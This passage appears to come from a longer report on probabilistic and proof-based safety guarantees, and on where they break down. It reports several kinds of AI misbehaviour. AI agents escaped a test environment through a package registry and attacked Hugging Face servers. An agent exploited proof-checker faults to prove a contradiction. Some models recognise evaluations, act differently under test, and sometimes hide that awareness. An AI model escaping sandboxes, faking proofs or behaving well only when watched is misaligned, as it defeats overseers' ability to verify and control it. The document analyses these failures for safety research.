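The user has to estimate *p*₁ by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all give the same class, *p*₁ is at least 99.3% at 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 1.23. If 100,000 copies all did, the radius would be 1.91. The algorithm generates the noise itself, so the guarantee holds against an attacker who knows everything except the noise. But it covers only whether the class changes, and the class may be wrong from the start. Increasing *σ* can increase the radius, but it makes the images harder for the network to classify.

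### Guaranteed Safe AI

Bound propagation and smoothing give guarantees about a network's outputs. A requirement that an AI system never causes serious harm is about consequences, so proving it also takes a description of the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework with three parts:

1. A world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
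2. A safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects.
3. A verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

The system that retries is a small example. Its states and probabilities are the world model, a crash probability of at most 1% could be the specification, and the supermartingale provides the proof.

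Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide, with verifiers ranging from level 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and automated searches for failures are levels 4 and 5. Methods that would cover every possible input if they ran forever are levels 6 and 7, and at level 8 the user also knows how much remains uncovered when the method stops. Level 9 is a proved bound, possibly zero, on the probability of failure, and level 10 is a proof short enough for people to read. They treat only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees.

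World models range from none, through simulators nobody can interpret and expert-audited causal models, to models proved to follow from the laws of physics. Above these, the highest level needs no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. Specifications range from none, through rules in ordinary language that another AI system interprets, to a complete account of what people want. A designer could combine a very strong model of a machine's sensors with a weaker one of the people around it.

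The AI system can remain a black box if the verifier checks each output, such as a plan or a piece of code, before anyone uses it. Human behaviour is hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling it with nondeterminism, as in the network connection example. The world model would contain a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the guarantee would have to hold for all of them.

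The world model may also be wrong. If it errs with probability at most *ε* at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With *ε* at 1 in 1,000, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest deploying a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. They also suggest monitors that detect when events depart from the model and switch control to a simpler backup system. A shorter deployment carries less risk, but the risk still accumulates over repeated deployments unless each new verification uses a better model.

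Dalrymple works at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The founding plan for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme also calls for a bound, not necessarily zero, on the probability of failure.

### A bound when the right theory is unknown

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, one of the paper's co-authors, published a way of handling uncertainty about the world model with other colleagues. They start with a list of theories about the world and a prior credence in each, and update these by Bayes' rule as data arrive. Each theory gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Averaging these probabilities, weighted by credence, can hide a serious danger. If a theory with 99.9% credence gives a one-in-a-million chance of harm and a theory with 0.1% credence gives 20%, the average is only about 0.02%, roughly a thousandth of the real risk if the second theory is true.

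Their bound uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. The proof that the true theory stays plausible uses a supermartingale. Let *π* be the prior credence in the true theory, *p* its current credence and *δ* a small number such as 1%. If the data come from the true theory, the expected value of 1/*p* never rises, so *δπ*/*p* is a valid danger score. It starts at *δ* and reaches 1 only if *p* falls to *δπ*. The probability that this ever happens is therefore at most *δ*, no matter how much data arrives and even if the data are not i.i.d.

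Suppose the true theory, whichever it is, had a prior credence of at least 1 in 1,000. With *δ* at 1%, the user keeps a list of every theory whose current credence is above 1 in 100,000. With probability at least 99%, the true theory never leaves this list, so the true probability of harm from any action is never above the highest probability calculated under the listed theories. A guardrail could block every action for which that highest probability is too high.

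This guarantee depends on the true theory being among those considered and on the credences being calculated correctly. That calculation is usually intractable, and nobody has proved that the neural networks proposed as a substitute are accurate enough. The bound can also be very cautious, since a single far-fetched theory can block a useful action until there is enough evidence against the theory.

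### Whether the world can be modelled well enough

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI mostly accept the mathematics but doubt that anyone can build the world models. Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has proved anything comparable about a machine in the physical world. Before NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in its software, but they did not prove that it would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk.

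Living things are even harder to model. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells and a virus may take years to cause harm. Even a perfect model would need data about the organism's starting state. In 2024 researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool that about a million developers use, makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that somebody still has to show that a world model matches reality, and he would rather have researchers list the threats and examine each one directly. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They give a good reason to write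 assumptions down, but they do not show that anyone can write down enough of them to support a proof.

Hatfield-Dodds also considers even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, far too large to verify. The network sizes in the verification contest support him. But his objection is to proving things about a network's weights, so it doesn't apply to a verifier that checks only the network's outputs. He also dismisses as irrelevant any proof that treats a computer's rounded numbers as real numbers. That is too strong, because rounding matters mainly for inputs close to the limit, and at least one tool in the contest, PyRAT, can allow for it.

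Much of the argument is about the machines that some companies use to make DNA to order. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed in 2023 that these machines should carry a proof that they cannot make anything dangerous. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The difficulty depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which could require only a program that compares each order with a list. An engineer could verify such a program without modelling a human body, but a new pathogen would not be on the list. Their paper also proposes an AI system that would bound the risk from any DNA sequence, and the critics' objection applies fully to that proposal.

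Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI system could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that a world predictable enough for that is predictable enough to model. This overlooks that the verifier's world model has to be right about every plan an attacker might choose, while the attacker has to predict the results of only one.

Tegmark and Omohundro, by contrast, hold that the threat of attack makes proof necessary, because only proof can provide safety against a capable adversary. Omohundro accepts that tests can bound the failure rate when real use resembles the tests, but he says an attacker looks for the strange inputs that the tests left out. He compares the task to building bridges, where engineers have reliable rules for safety and a computer could check a proof that a new design follows them. A critic replied that those rules work because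 designers want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted a bridge to fall could design one that collapses while following every rule. Omohundro agreed that today's rules would not stop a powerful adversary, and said that proofs would have to cover everything an adversary could do.

Another exchange concerned the container ship that lost power in 2024 and destroyed a bridge in Baltimore. A sceptic asked how anyone could prove that a ship will not lose power. The proof is trivial on a circuit diagram, where the power supply never fails, and impossible at the level of atoms. Omohundro answered that proofs cannot prevent physical failures, but they can bound how often failures occur and limit an attacker's ability to cause them. He said that he and Tegmark mainly want proofs about software, hardware and records, rather than about which DNA is safe. He also claimed that every safe system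 has a proof of its safety. That is false for programs with unlimited memory, as the halting problem shows, and for real computers the proof may be far too long to find.

The computer scientist Agustín Martínez Suñé objected that Dickson had misdescribed the proposal, which requires a bound on the probability of failure, not a failure rate of zero. Dickson replied that the difference hardly matters for the worst threats, because limiting a DNA machine to making a weapon 1% of the time would achieve little, and proving even a weak bound would take nearly as detailed a model as proving a strong one.

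A bound can hold against an attacker. The 0.52% bound for the system that retries holds against an attacker who controls the connection, because the calculation takes the worst case over everything the attacker can do. But an attacker who can start the system 1,000 times has up to a 99.5% chance of causing at least one crash. Martínez Suñé is therefore right that the bound need not be zero, but it must be low enough for the number of attempts an attacker can make. Even a low bound does not answer Dickson's main objection, because an attacker may also do something that is not in the model.

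### Four conditions for a safety proof

Kang and Kim identify four conditions that any proof of safety depends on but cannot establish. One is that the program that checks the proof accepts only valid proofs. Lean, a widely used proof checker, failed this condition in 2026. According to Kang and Kim, version 4.32.1 fixed a fault found with the help of an OpenAI model in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks every proof. Version 4.34.0 fixed three more faults that OpenAI had reported after using AI to attack the checker. An OpenAI agent had found two ways to use one of these three to prove a contradiction. Anyone who can prove a contradiction can prove any statement, including that a dangerous program is safe.

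These faults matter for Omohundro's plan to let untrusted AI systems write programs and proofs that the programs are safe. The plan is sound if the proof checker is sound, but an AI system that finds a fault in the checker could get a false proof accepted. Kang and Kim suggest checking each proof again with an independent program, keeping the kernel small enough for people to inspect, or proving the kernel itself correct.

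The axioms must also be consistent, and for proofs of safety that is enough to make the conclusion true. Suppose the axioms proved a program safe when some input makes it break the rule. Following the program's steps on that input would give a proof from the same axioms that it breaks the rule, so the axioms would be inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent set of axioms with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. This is a small worry in practice, because it applies to all proofs from the same axioms and mathematicians have studied the question for a century.

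The definitions must mean what people intend. A proof that a program meets its specification for "no escape" gives little assurance if the specification omits a way to escape. In mathematics too, only people who read the definitions can confirm that a proved statement is the one a mathematician had in mind. The catalogue of computer-checked proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026 listed its own review status as unchecked.

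Finally, the real system must do nothing that the model cannot do. OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 through a package registry, a service that supplies software. In the model behind the company's tests, the registry only delivered packages, but the real one could also be made to send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim point out that a proof of safety for that model would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped. Dickson raises the same problem for buyers, who cannot easily tell whether a machine matches the design in the proof.

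In a probabilistic guarantee, the numbers in the model have to match reality too. If the 0.01 in the first retry example came from 299 attempts without a failure, it is an upper bound at 95% confidence. The crash probability of 0.10% is then one too, provided that the rest of the model is right, even though the calculation is exact.

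## How a valid calculation gives a wrong probability

A correct calculation can give a wrong probability if it rests on a false assumption. In the earlier example, three versions of a program each fail with probability 10⁻⁵ in any hour. If their failures are independent, the probability that two fail together is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. But if one failure in a hundred comes from a mistake that two of the versions share, those two fail together with probability 10⁻⁷, which is more than 300 times as high. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so checking it can't show whether the failures are independent.

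### Programs that fail together

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes the 1986 experiment, in which students separately wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor, producing 241 results for each input. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran each one on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a program that had already passed several million tests.

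Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. At these rates, if failures were independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so the expected number of shared failures would be 0.3 if the two programs failed independently.

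About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but sometimes does at the limited precision they had to use. Others forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0° or 180°. Programmers working separately may have made the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested versions of only one small program, and that several versions might still be better than one.

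Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the language did not help much. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents used the circle that passes through all three points, which for a long, thin triangle is larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

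Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a group of three that followed the majority failed 131 times, a reduction of about two thirds. A calculation that assumed independent failures would have given an average of about 0.3 for the group, a reduction of more than 99.9%.

The same calculation appears when several AI agents check each other's work. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) calls the resulting error quiet, because the calculation gives a reassuring number and no warning that its assumption is false. It adds that the error is likely to matter most in work such as clinical triage, where rules require a second reviewer because mistakes have serious consequences.

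### Judges that depend on the system

Independence can also fail between a system and the data testers use to judge it. Conformal prediction, for example, needs calibration cases from outside the training data, because a model usually makes smaller errors on cases it was trained on.

*Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, examines statistical methods for certifying a model's behaviour. Many of these methods rely on proxy data, such as the verdicts of another model trained to recognise harmful answers. The paper shows that proxy data can introduce dependencies that break the proof's assumptions, so a system can appear certified while it violates the safety constraint. It also derives conditions sufficient to make such a certificate valid again.

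Suppose a model gives 500 harmful answers to 10,000 questions. A judging model flags 450 of them, so the developers conclude that it catches 90% of harmful answers. They then train the first model until the judge flags nothing. If this removes the kinds of harmful answer that the judge flags and leaves the rest, the model still gives harmful answers to 50 in 10,000 questions, or 0.5%. A tester who runs 10,000 new questions and sees no flags will calculate, using the rule of three and the 90% detection rate, that the harmful share is at most 0.033% at 95% confidence. The true share is 15 times as high. The detection rate was correct when the developers measured it, but it no longer applies after training because the remaining harmful answers are the ones the judge misses.

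Adding judges helps only if they miss different things. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticizes Anthropic's safety report on the model because the evaluators came largely from the same model family as the model they evaluated, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. This shows that some of the report's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify, not that the model is unsafe.

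### When real use differs from the tests

Tests provide little evidence about conditions they did not include. The first Ariane 5 rocket exploded in June 1996 because of code left over from Ariane 4. The code converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number always stayed within that limit on Ariane 4's flight path. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, so the number became too large and the navigation system shut down. More successful flights of Ariane 4 would have lowered the statistical bound on the code's failure rate without revealing the problem.

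A bound on the failure rate can be adjusted for a change in conditions if the size of the change is known. The usual measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) points out that if this distance is at most *τ*, the failure rate in real use can exceed the rate in the tests by at most *τ*. If the certified rate is 0.1% and the distance is 2%, the rate in real use is therefore guaranteed only to be at most 2.1%, which is 21 times the certified figure. Finding a reliable value for *τ* is a separate statistical problem that may need a lot of data from real use.

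Guarantees for small groups are more fragile. Suppose that 5% of test cases involve patients with a rare condition, and the system handles all of them correctly. If real use differs from the tests by 2%, the whole difference could be failures among these patients. The system could then fail for 40% of them, since 2 is 40% of 5.

The system may change too. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* limits each certificate to one distribution of tasks, one set of model versions and one arrangement of agents. A team that replaces one model with a newer version needs a new certificate, even if that version is better at nearly everything.

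### Models that recognise tests

A language model can make tests unrepresentative by behaving differently when it recognises them. Suppose a model fails in 2% of ordinary cases but recognises 80% of test cases and never fails in those. Its failure rate in testing is then 0.4%, so it has a 30% chance of passing all 299 cases in a test. A model that failed in 2% of all cases, recognised or not, would have a 0.24% chance. If a model recognised every test case, no number of tests would reveal the failures.

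Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study of training designed to stop models from secretly breaking rules. After this training, the models broke rules less often in tests, but they also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Experiments showed that this awareness reduced secret rule-breaking, so the researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

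*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well 12 models can distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. Each model answered up to five questions about every record, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to measure a model's performance. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The reported result is the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. Results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than its predecessors. In an earlier study of nine models, the best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which a model acts as an agent.

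Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on how often models think about tests without being asked, since a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. The limit fails if a model recognises a test but hides this. The records of real use also came from public sources, which may not resemble any one company's traffic. The models' judgements depended partly on which model had written a record, and all of them judged text by Claude models to be more like real use.

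Reading what a model writes is not enough to detect whether it is aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, says that the company's researchers examined the model's internal activations during behavioural tests. In about 29% of conversations, they found signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested. About six in seven of the turns with clear signs of awareness showed them only in the activations. Anthropic calls the rates of awareness for the later Mythos 5 "significant, and not always verbalized".

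How much test awareness changes behaviour is less clear. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals of this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may therefore behave worse in real use than in tests. But wondering whether a request is a test may also help the model recognise misuse, in which case suppressing the signals removes a safeguard that works in real use too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues that found little change in reasoning models' behaviour when the models said they were in a test.

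Even a small average effect would be a problem for a statistical guarantee, because the guarantee needs a limit on the difference between tests and real use, and nobody has one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable.

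### Inputs that an attacker chooses

Suppose one input in 10¹² makes a system fail. A million random tests have a one-in-a-million chance of including such an input, and a billion have only a 0.1% chance. The system is extremely reliable for users whose inputs resemble the tests, but an attacker needs only one input that makes it fail and can use that input repeatedly.

How hard that input is to find depends on what each attempt reveals, as well as on the failure rate. If a wrong guess gives no sign of how close it was, as with a password, an attacker who tries inputs at random needs about 10¹² attempts. If each attempt reveals which half of the remaining inputs contains the failure, 40 attempts are enough, because 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 × 10¹². Error messages, response times and the program's own code can all help an attacker narrow the search. By contrast, the bounds for randomised algorithms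 such as Miller–Rabin hold even for inputs chosen by an attacker.

Some guarantees hold against one kind of attacker but not another. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes a fast way to check whether small changes to an input, such as an image, could alter a classifier's answer. With the error rate set to 1%, the check wrongly approves at most 1% of images on average, even if an attacker makes the worst possible small change to each one. But this average is over original images drawn from the same distribution as the calibration images. The guarantee gives no protection against an attacker who also chooses the original image, because that attacker can search for one that the check wrongly approves.

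An attacker can also be an AI system. The OpenAI agents that escaped from a validated test environment in July 2026 were working on tasks that required breaking into computer systems. Kang and Kim report that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and ran code on dozens of its servers.

Attackers also undermine calculations about several layers of protection. A designer whose three safeguards each fail once in 1,000 ordinary cases might multiply the rates and expect all three to fail together once in a billion cases. An attacker who studies the safeguards can find a weakness in each and exploit all three at once. The failures are then neither random nor independent, so the product of the three rates no longer describes the risk.

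### The chance that the argument is wrong

Each of these assumptions can fail without anyone noticing, so a calculated probability is only the probability if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write this as

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A is the proposition that the argument is sound. A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose a report calculates this as 10⁻⁹, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the probability of catastrophe is 1% if it is flawed. The sound case contributes about 10⁻⁹ to the total probability, and the flawed case contributes 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵. The total is about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the report's figure. A better calculation that lowered the report's figure to 10⁻¹² would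 barely change the total.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations, and Ord and colleagues give an example of each. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, using a theory of heat that left out radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

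Ord and colleagues cite several studies of error rates. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one analysis estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Ord and colleagues use the dosing errors to suggest that one mistake in 1,000 simple calculations is a reasonable figure for risk analysts.

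Their main example is particle colliders, which some people feared might create a black hole or a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. One influential analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put the risk from such matter below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Its argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step gives a 0.3% chance that the argument is flawed.

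The analysis did have a flaw, because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or the Moon. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare survival is, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected calculation gave a risk below 10⁻¹² per year, lower than the original figure. The case supports the claim that careful safety arguments contain undetected flaws, but it also shows that a flaw in the argument doesn't always mean there is a danger.

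### Whether the extra numbers are only guesses

P(not A) and P(X | not A) are guesses. Ord and colleagues accept that few people have any idea what the risk would be if the argument failed, but they say that even crude estimates can change the conclusion. Anyone who accepts the report's figure of 10⁻⁹ is also guessing, because it is right only if the second term, P(X | not A)P(not A), is much smaller. If the chance of a flaw were one in a thousand, the risk given a flaw would have to be well below one in a million.

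Whether that is plausible depends on what someone would have believed without the argument. An engineer who finds a flaw in a proof that a new bridge is safe can fall back on the ordinary failure rate of new bridges, and needn't expect the bridge to fall. A physicist who thought beforehand that a collider had one chance in a million of destroying the Earth could return to that figure if the safety argument failed. The second term would then be 0.001 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹, and the total would be only twice the report's figure. The formula is correct for any choice of numbers, but it gives a much higher risk only if there was reason to worry without the argument.

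Ord and colleagues answer several other objections. Doubt about an argument could lower a probability as well as raise it, but a calculated value close to zero can rise much more than it can fall. Their method does not forbid dropping a pencil on the grounds that it might destroy the world, because not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so. Their own argument may also be flawed, but if it would raise an estimate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶, even a 10% chance that it is right raises the estimate to about 10⁻⁷, a hundredfold increase.

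They also recommend supporting a conclusion with several independent arguments. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk is 1% when both are flawed, the second term drops from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸. But experts can make the same mistake in separate arguments, as the students did in separate programs. If one flaw in ten affects both arguments, the second term is at least 10⁻⁶, a hundred times its value for independent arguments.

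Some safety claims use probabilities far lower than this reasoning could support. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk about collider safety, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which considers how courts should treat such claims. A court cannot usefully compare 10⁻⁴⁰ with 10⁻²⁰, because in either case almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the calculation is wrong.

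### Choosing a reference class

The studies of error rates cover other kinds of work, so they do not show how often safety arguments are flawed. Retractions suggest a rate between 0.1% and 1%, while audits cited by Ord and colleagues found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets. Every event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the data do not show which class to use. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

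After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up during its launch in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 25 had failed, but many of those were early designs, and Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets. The shuttle itself had flown 24 times without a loss. By the rule for tests without a failure, this was consistent at 95% confidence with a loss rate of up to 12%. Those 24 flights also included none from the most relevant class, launches in similar cold, because no shuttle had taken off on a morning as cold as *Challenger*'s.

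A broad reference class provides plenty of data but includes cases that differ in important ways. Narrowing the class makes the cases more relevant but leaves fewer of them. Random sampling avoids the problem of choosing a class for questions about the sampled population, because the sampling defines the class. The problem returns when someone applies the result to a new version of the system or to different users.

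### Acting without an agreed probability

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where they cannot. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that show why a single credence may not capture this uncertainty. In his example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow.

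No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first choice implies that black has a probability below 1/3, but the second implies that red or yellow has a probability below 2/3, so black must be above 1/3. People who choose this way prefer bets with known probabilities. A strict Bayesian considers this a mistake, but others think it is a reasonable response to missing information.

Imprecise probability describes such a state of belief with a set of probabilities instead of one. For the urn, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. A cautious decision-maker can judge each option by the least favourable probability in the set, much as a probabilistic model checker assumes the worst case for every choice that has no probability.

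This approach has drawbacks. If the set contains every possible prior distribution, even a million tests without a failure barely narrow the range, because some of the priors are extreme enough to outweigh any record. The philosopher Adam Elga has pointed out another problem. Suppose someone thinks the probability of rain is somewhere between 10% and 80%. One bet loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 otherwise, and a second bet wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 otherwise. At 80%, the first has an expected loss of $5, and at 10%, the second has an expected loss of $7.50. Someone who judges each bet by its worst case will refuse both, although taking both guarantees a gain of $5. Considering the two bets together avoids this, but people often have to make choices one at a time.

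Bayesians reply that decisions require probabilities anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the engineers who warned against launching *Challenger* also had no large statistical trials to draw on. It argues that risk managers routinely have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities based on expert judgement, and have no alternative when doing nothing is one of the options. An official who refuses to spend $1 million to prevent a $1 billion loss is acting as if the probability of that loss were below 1 in 1,000, even if nobody states that number.

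This shows that a decision implies a limit on the probability, but not that there is good evidence for one exact value. Often the decision doesn't require an exact value. If the calculated 10⁻⁹ and the revised 10⁻⁵ are the lowest and highest defensible credences, a person who would accept any risk below 1 in 10,000 can go ahead without choosing between them. If the limit is 1 in a million, the decision depends on which credence is right. Evidence about how likely the argument is to be flawed, and what would happen if it were, could settle that, but a more accurate calculation of the 10⁻⁹ would not.

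## Probabilistic evidence in decisions about AI systems

A limit on acceptable risk is most useful if people choose it before they see the estimate. Regulators of aircraft, industrial plants and nuclear reactors have set numerical limits this way for decades, while AI developers mostly describe the risks of their systems in words.

### Numerical targets in older industries

The aviation target of one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ flight hours comes from accident records. When regulators set it, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per 10⁷ hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a catastrophe, so they divided 10⁻⁷ by 100 to get a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. Failures that could kill a few people on board have a limit of 10⁻⁷ per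 hour. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable engineers calculate that failure to be, which gives some protection against wrong calculations.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Equipment that acts only in emergencies meets SIL 1 if it fails between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of the times it is needed. Each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 means between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Suppose a chemical tank would overflow once in ten years without an automatic shut-off, and its owner will tolerate one overflow in 20,000 years. The shut-off may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which requires SIL 3. Engineers can calculate whether the hardware achieves this from the failure rates of its valves and sensors. For the software,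 the standard instead recommends design and testing methods that become more demanding at each level.

Nuclear regulators use the core-damage frequency, which is how often an accident would seriously damage a reactor's fuel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for at most 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. Analysts list the events that could start an accident and multiply the frequency of each by the probability that the safety systems then fail. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails once in 1,000 attempts, that sequence of failures contributes one in a million per year. Analysts then add up the contributions of all the sequences they have thought of to get the core-damage frequency.

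The commission's first large study, in 1975, estimated the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Reviewers reported in 1978 that they could not tell whether the figure was too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. By 2011, five large power reactors had melted down in roughly 14,500 reactor-years worldwide, or about 1 per 2,900 reactor-years. That is more than three times the American limit, although one of the reactors was a Soviet design to which the limit never applied, and a single tsunami caused three of the five meltdowns. The 1975 study was more successful at ranking dangers. It found that small leaks and operators' mistakes mattered more than the huge pipe breaks that had worried engineers most, and a small leak and operators' mistakes together caused the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

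### Why aviation software has no failure rate

Aviation engineers do not apply the 10⁻⁹ target directly to software. Under the standard DO-178C, they give each program a level from A to E according to the worst harm its failure could cause. Level A, for software that could cause a catastrophe, has 71 objectives, Level D has 26, and Level E has none. Developers must, for example, trace the code to written requirements. At Level C, their tests must execute every statement in the program. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If a program acts only when three conditions are all true, developers need four tests, one with all three true and three that each make a different condition false.

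Hardware wears out at measurable rates, but software fails in situations that its programmers handled wrongly. No feasible test could confirm a software failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. DO-178C therefore states that a software level does not imply a failure rate, and analysts may not use such a rate in their calculations as they would use the failure rate of a valve.

This approach depends on the requirements being right. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down because of false readings from one sensor. The software did what its requirements specified. Boeing had underestimated how serious such a failure would be, partly because it assumed that pilots would correct it within seconds.

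A language model could not meet objectives like these, because nobody can trace its weights to written requirements. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that no equivalent standard exists for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Developers therefore have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

### Safety cases

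One way to justify that decision is with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the method to industries such as aerospace and nuclear power and compare it with the versions proposed for frontier AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, so someone must still decide what risk is unacceptable.

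A safety case breaks its main claim into smaller ones until each rests directly on evidence, which may be a proof, test results or an expert's judgement. For an AI system, the argument might be that the system cannot cause a particular harm, that other controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try.

Barrett and colleagues examined an argument of the first type, for the claim that releasing a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. For new kinds of attack that nobody can test for in advance, the argument relies on the developer being able to detect the attack and take the model offline within seven days.

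In Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, reviewers first look for defeaters, which are reasons why an argument might fail. Until someone refutes a defeater, the claim it affects and every claim above it count as unsupported, however probable they seem. Assessors assign probabilities only after this stage.

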